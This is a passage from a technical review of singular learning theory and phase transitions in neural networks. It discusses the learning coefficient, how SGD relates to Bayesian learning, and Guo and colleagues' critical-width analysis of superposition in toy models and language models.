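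But λ fell in some stages, including the one in which the induction circuit began to form, whereas in the toy model it rose at every jump. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation of these stages an open problem. They call the link to Bayesian learning an analogy and say that nobody has yet established a causal connection between changes in λ and changes in structure.

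Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues tested the trade-off between loss and λ more directly in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters to predict the next output in sequences of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule. The rules came from a fixed set of M. The network could memorise the set or use ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training rules, but its λ should grow with M.

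If both formulas hold and the constants cancel, ridge regression has the lower free energy as long as

(log n)/n > (difference in loss)/(difference in λ)

The left side shrinks as n grows, so memorisation is eventually favoured. Carroll and colleagues used training time in place of n and found roughly the expected pattern. With few rules, the network went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 rules, it first approached ridge regression and then turned towards memorising. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the network began to approach ridge regression first, although it unexpectedly levelled off above M = 32.

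With 362 rules or more, the network went to ridge regression and stayed there, although the Bayesian formula implies that it should always leave eventually. Carroll and colleagues give three possible reasons, without deciding between them: limited capacity, too little training, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. They conclude that training qualitatively resembles Bayesian selection, but under principles that nobody has yet worked out.

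In 2023 nobody had established a Bayesian phase transition outside toy models. The transformer studies did not establish one either, because they estimated λ for trained networks and did not sample the posterior at different values of n to test whether it switches. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the approach to networks that learn from rewards, still describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and its connection to the stages seen in transformers as a conjecture.

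### The step from Bayes to gradient descent

Some accounts leave out this difference. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes a network in training as consistently minimising its free energy. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins, after a delay, to solve new ones. Carroll and colleagues note that grokking tends to lower complexity, so the simple trade-off between a lower loss and a higher λ does not explain it, although the smaller terms in the free energy might.

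This objection had already come up in the discussion of *my criticism of singular learning theory*, a 2023 LessWrong post by Joar Skalse. A defender of the theory listed the relation between the posterior and SGD among its unsettled questions. Another commenter, also broadly sympathetic, thought the distinction between the two was "much more important than many people realize", and cited as evidence networks that learn modular addition, which sometimes memorise their examples even though a general solution is available. Skalse's main complaint was that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well, but he agreed that it would probably be useful for understanding phase shifts in training.

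Even for purely Bayesian learning, Watanabe's formula becomes exact only as n goes to infinity with the network held fixed. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that at finite n the error can be very large in networks with many parameters, perhaps growing exponentially with their number. The toy network has only 18 parameters, and the neglected constants still moved its crossing from 445 to 601. Its success is little evidence of how accurate the formula is for networks with millions of parameters.

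Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) make some progress on the relation to SGD in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late phase of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach. They derive that, for reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, which has a different effective temperature, adjusted for which weights SGD can reach. They also report experimental support on several models and datasets. But the result describes the distribution within a region after a long run, if a steady distribution exists there, while the jumps are moves between regions.

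*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) also starts from the training process, and studies how the shape of the loss on a fixed dataset affects noisy descent with small steps. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) instead treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a separate small Bayesian model, which allows measurements along the path without a proof that SGD as a whole follows the posterior.

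Even λ may have no meaning where it would matter most. It is defined at a minimum of the loss, but in the linear networks that Levine discusses, each plateau lies near a saddle, a stationary point from which the loss still falls in some directions. The volume of nearby settings with a loss no higher than the saddle's does not shrink to zero, so it yields no λ, though the standard estimator still returns a number. Levine calls it a central open question whether the Bayesian geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects, and proposes linear networks as the first test because both the geometry and gradient descent's behavior can be calculated exactly there. A possible replacement for λ would count the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. One could then check whether this new quantity rises as the loss falls.

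## Does a sharp transition survive in large models, and can superposition be switched off?

The networks solved exactly so far have two to six features, too few for a phase transition in the strict sense. However, compressed sensing, a closely related problem in mathematics, has a transition that does become sharp in large systems. The problem is to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of measurements. The toy model does much the same when it reconstructs n features from m hidden values.

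In several standard settings, compressed sensing needs on the order of k log(n/k) measurements to recover a list of n numbers with k nonzero entries. As the number of measurements rises past about that level, recovery goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success, and the change becomes a true jump as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. Elhage and colleagues called the similarity to their own phase changes "suspicious" but did not find the connection obvious. Compressed sensing recovers the whole list, while their phase diagrams follow a single feature.

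The toy model also has a simpler method of recovery. A compressed-sensing algorithm can search for the sparsest list that fits the measurements, while the toy model uses only one matrix multiplication, a bias and a ReLU. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to k² to read back every combination of k active features, while sparse optimisation needs a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

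*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses the toy model's own readout when every feature is either 0 or 1 and the readout only has to identify the active ones. If the active features are random and the directions are well spread, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to about m/log n active features, close to the compressed-sensing limit. If an adversary chooses the active features, the guarantee drops to about √m, even for the most evenly spread directions. These theorems take the directions as given, so they don't establish whether a network that minimises its loss would store every feature.

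### Ten thousand features

Guo and colleagues addressed that question by training much larger versions of the toy model. Most of their networks have n = 10,000 equally important features. In the main example, each feature is active on 0.5% of inputs, so an average input has E = 50 active features. The values of active features are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The control parameter is the width m, the number of hidden dimensions.

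In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguishes them. Features in one group have norms around 1 and those in the other have norms near 0. As the width grows, more features join the first group, until at a critical width the second group is empty and all the norms are nearly equal. Guo and colleagues call the two regimes partial and full representation. Their order parameter is r/n, where

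r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

is the effective number of stored features. If k features have equal norms and the rest have norm zero, r is exactly k.

The critical width comes from comparing two sources of loss. Leaving out a feature adds its average squared value, about u = (4/3)E/n, to the loss at any width. Storing it adds interference from the other active features to its readout. When the network spreads many more than m directions as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m, so if it stores every feature, the interference has a variance of about (4/3)E/m.

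A negative bias has to silence the inactive features, which outnumber the active ones by about 200 to 1. This takes a bias of roughly √(2 ln 200) ≈ 3.3 standard deviations of the interference. But the bias also distorts the values of the active features, even after the weights adjust to it, and this distortion accounts for most of the remaining loss. The cost of storing a feature comes to about

(2/3) × E²/(nm) × ln(n/E)

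The two costs are equal at a width of ½E ln(n/E), which is 132 here. However, every additional feature also adds interference to all the others. This doubles the width at which storing the last feature pays off:

m* = E ln(n/E) ≈ 265

Guo and colleagues count their trained networks as fully representing from a width of 350, so the formula underestimates the critical width by up to a quarter. It captures the effect of sparsity, because the critical points for different values of E line up once the width is divided by E ln(n/E). The constant in front, which is 1 for these feature values, is less reliable. Under the formula, the critical width grows when active values vary more, but in the trained networks it shrinks. A numerical version of the calculation with fewer simplifications correctly shows it shrinking.

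The expression for m* has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound, which strengthens the parallel drawn in 2022. In Guo and colleagues' interpretation, the minimum width needed to decode the features with a simple threshold is also the minimum width needed for storing them all to be worthwhile.

The same approximation shows what kind of transition this is. If the network stores a fraction ρ = r/n of its features, its loss is

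L = u × (1 − ρ + ρ² m*/(2m))

Below the critical width m*, the loss is lowest when the stored fraction ρ equals m/m*, and above m* it is lowest at ρ = 1. The stored fraction therefore rises to 1 without a jump. At m*, the lowest loss and its slope are continuous and only the second derivative jumps, so the transition is continuous, unlike the first-order one in the two-feature diagram. The trained networks follow this formula only loosely, because it requires ln(n/E) to be very large.

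But the continuity depends on the choice of order parameter. The norm of a single feature still goes from near 0 to around 1 when the network starts to store it. Similarly, as a glass of ice water takes up heat, the share of liquid rises gradually from 0 to 1, but each part is either ice or water.

| | Well below the critical width | Well above it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored features | More than m, fewer than n | All n |
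| Norms | Two groups | One group |
| Loss per feature | About (4/3)E/n | About (2/3)(E²/(nm)) ln(n/E) |
| Effect of doubling E | Loss doubles | Loss nearly quadruples |
| Effect of doubling m | Small | Loss halves |
| Superposition | Present | Present |

The last row matters most for interpretability. At every width, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, and the number of features per dimension peaks near the transition. The transition separates networks that drop some features from networks that drop none, and both kinds use superposition.

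Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others, with the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i^ε. The network then stores the frequent features first and gives them more room, the critical width rises, and the loss falls. But the two groups of norms stay distinct only up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, the norms vary continuously from one feature to the next, with no clear transition. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow this kind of law with an exponent near 1. If the features of a language model do too, they are at the edge of the range in which the transition exists.

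The theory treats interference as random noise with a bell-curve distribution, which slightly overestimates the loss, and assumes that the features form two uniform groups. Guo and colleagues say that a strictly sharp transition requires E and m to be large and both to be much smaller than n. Their phase diagrams all use 10,000 features, so they don't show whether the border sharpens with size. Physicists expect fluctuations to grow near a continuous transition, but the variation in r/n across ten random seeds increased only mildly below the transition, and the relative variation in the loss had no peak there. Guo and colleagues did not locate the critical point precisely enough to study it in detail.

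The earlier paper *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) solves the model for equally important features in the thermodynamic limit, with separate matrices for encoding and decoding. It assumes that the network treats all features alike, which leaves only three numbers to optimise: the strength of each feature's own signal, the bias and the size of the interference. For features with density p, the loss per feature is of order p when m/n is much smaller than p, and falls to about p²n/m when m/n is much larger. Guo and colleagues find the same scaling on the two sides of their transition, but the features in their narrow networks are not all alike. *The Persian Rug* also shows that replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on each output separately improves the loss by at most a constant factor.

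*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) distinguishes weak superposition, where the network stores only about as many features as it has dimensions, from strong superposition, where it stores nearly all the features. With strong superposition, the loss is inversely proportional to the width m for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlaps between feature directions shrink like 1/m. With weak superposition, the loss depends on how often the features the network doesn't store occur.

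### Can a model avoid superposition?

Under the heading "Phase Changes as Cause For Hope", Elhage and colleagues argued from their phase diagrams that if superposition is a phase with a sharp border, there must be a regime where it is completely absent. It may be possible to push models into that regime, which would answer the worry that developers can reduce superposition but never eliminate it. A model without superposition would be useful even if it performed badly, because researchers would know its features and could use them as a ground truth for studying normal models.

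The phase diagrams in "Toy Models of Superposition" include a region without superposition, but their axes are sparsity and importance, which are mostly properties of the data and the task. The hope of switching superposition off therefore depends on whether realistic data fall in that region.

Guo and colleagues show that a sharp transition does not survive in large models when features are sparse, independent and equally important. Suppose a network gives m features a dimension each and ignores the rest. It could also store one of the ignored features in an antipodal pair with one of the m. As in the two-feature diagram, the gain is roughly proportional to the density p and the penalty to p². With their feature values, the gain is (4/3)p − p² and the penalty is (4/3)p², so the pair lowers the loss at any density below 4/7. At a density of 0.5%, the gain is about 200 times the penalty. Below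 4/7, therefore, no network narrower than the number of features can reach its lowest loss without superposition.

Superposition may be easier to avoid when features differ in importance. According to the border calculated earlier for two features, p = 2I/(1 + I), a sparse feature is not worth pairing if its importance is less than about p/2 times its partner's. At a density of 0.5%, it would have to be 400 times less important. Elhage and colleagues note that many features of language are far sparser, such as references to little-known people, which presumably occur in fewer than one in a million tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). Two features that rare would be worth pairing unless one were about two million times less important than the other. Features that often occur together make worse pairs, but a network with thousands of features can probably find partners that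 rarely do.

Developers can change the training objective, however. In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by adding a penalty on the total size of the hidden values, though this raised the loss. The penalty works roughly by dropping features below a certain importance, so it can remove more than necessary when features are equally important. If the two features of an antipodal pair are never active together, neither affects the other's error or penalty, so a penalty strong enough to remove one removes both.

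Liu and colleagues controlled superposition with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step. In toy networks with 1,000 features, strong decay reduced the number of stored features to about the network's width. Reversing the sign of the decay, so that it pulled all weight-vector norms towards 1, made the networks store nearly all the features. The stored fraction changed smoothly between these extremes, and the networks with more superposition had lower losses. A developer can therefore reduce superposition, but this experiment showed no sharp threshold at which it disappears.

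Another option is to remove the shortage of dimensions. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer tried this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, which they summarise in a comment published with "Toy Models of Superposition". They gave a modified toy model enough neurons that features did not have to share them, and found a way to initialise and train it that made the neurons monosemantic, meaning that each responded to only one feature. They write that, in some limits, monosemanticity may not reduce performance. This is compatible with the antipodal-pair argument, which applies only when there are fewer dimensions than features.

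A large model without superposition would need more neurons. Elhage and colleagues argued that the main constraint is computation, not the number of neurons. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their neurons on each input, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. The researchers saw this as a reason to think that competitive models without superposition remain possible, but they did not build one.

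Anthropic's next major step was to accept superposition and look for the features afterwards. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already listed this approach, called dictionary learning, and given its main advantage as leaving the model's performance untouched. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers wrote that counterexamples had persuaded them that sparse architectures were not enough to stop neurons from responding to several features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. The border between partial and full representation matters more for this approach, since no method can recover a feature that the model never stored.

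### Evidence from language models

Guo and colleagues trained no language models, but they cite two studies whose results are consistent with theirs. In one, Liu and colleagues analysed four families of open models and reported that all show strong superposition, with loss roughly inversely proportional to width. Loss in the toy model follows the same relation above the critical width. But wider language models usually also have more layers and parameters, and several other theories predict that loss falls as a power of model size.

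The other study, Sarkar and Deka's *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), estimates a critical width. It examines distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher was Pythia-410M, an open language model with a width of 1,024. Using a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers, Sarkar and Deka counted about 28,700 features (n), of which about 218 (E) were active at a time. Their formula for the critical width is equivalent to E ln(n/E), which gives about 1,065 for this layer. Two other layers gave 1,147 and 1,186. By these estimates, the teacher is slightly too narrow to represent all of its features.

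They then trained five students with widths from 128 to 1,024 and compared the remaining gap between student and teacher with the predicted loss from missing features.

| Student width | Features the student should drop | Predicted loss (arbitrary units) | Measured gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
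| 768 | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

A straight line fits the measured gap against the predicted loss closely (R² = 0.993), but only if it includes a constant of about 0.6. Without the constant, the fit is worse than guessing the average gap. Sarkar and Deka attribute the constant to the architecture. However, the widest student has the same width and depth as the teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly and have no gap. Its gap of 0.586 more likely reflects limits of the training. Training may also explain part of the difference between the other students. The students also differ in parameter count as well as width, from 18 million parameters in the narrowest to 405 million in the widest.

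The number of features is also uncertain. The autoencoder had room for 32,768 features and used 28,665 of them, so a larger one might have found more. Sarkar and Deka list using a single autoencoder size as a limitation.

Sarkar and Deka also tested whether six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code, could still be read from the students' internal values. All six could, even at a width of 128, where the theory predicts that the student drops 88% of the teacher's features. They conclude that the students lose thousands of fine-grained features, but they have not yet checked individual ones.

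Even if the estimates are right, the experiment does not test for a transition, because all five students are narrower than the predicted threshold of 1,065. A smooth power law in the width, with one more adjustable parameter, fits the five measurements slightly better than the straight line does.
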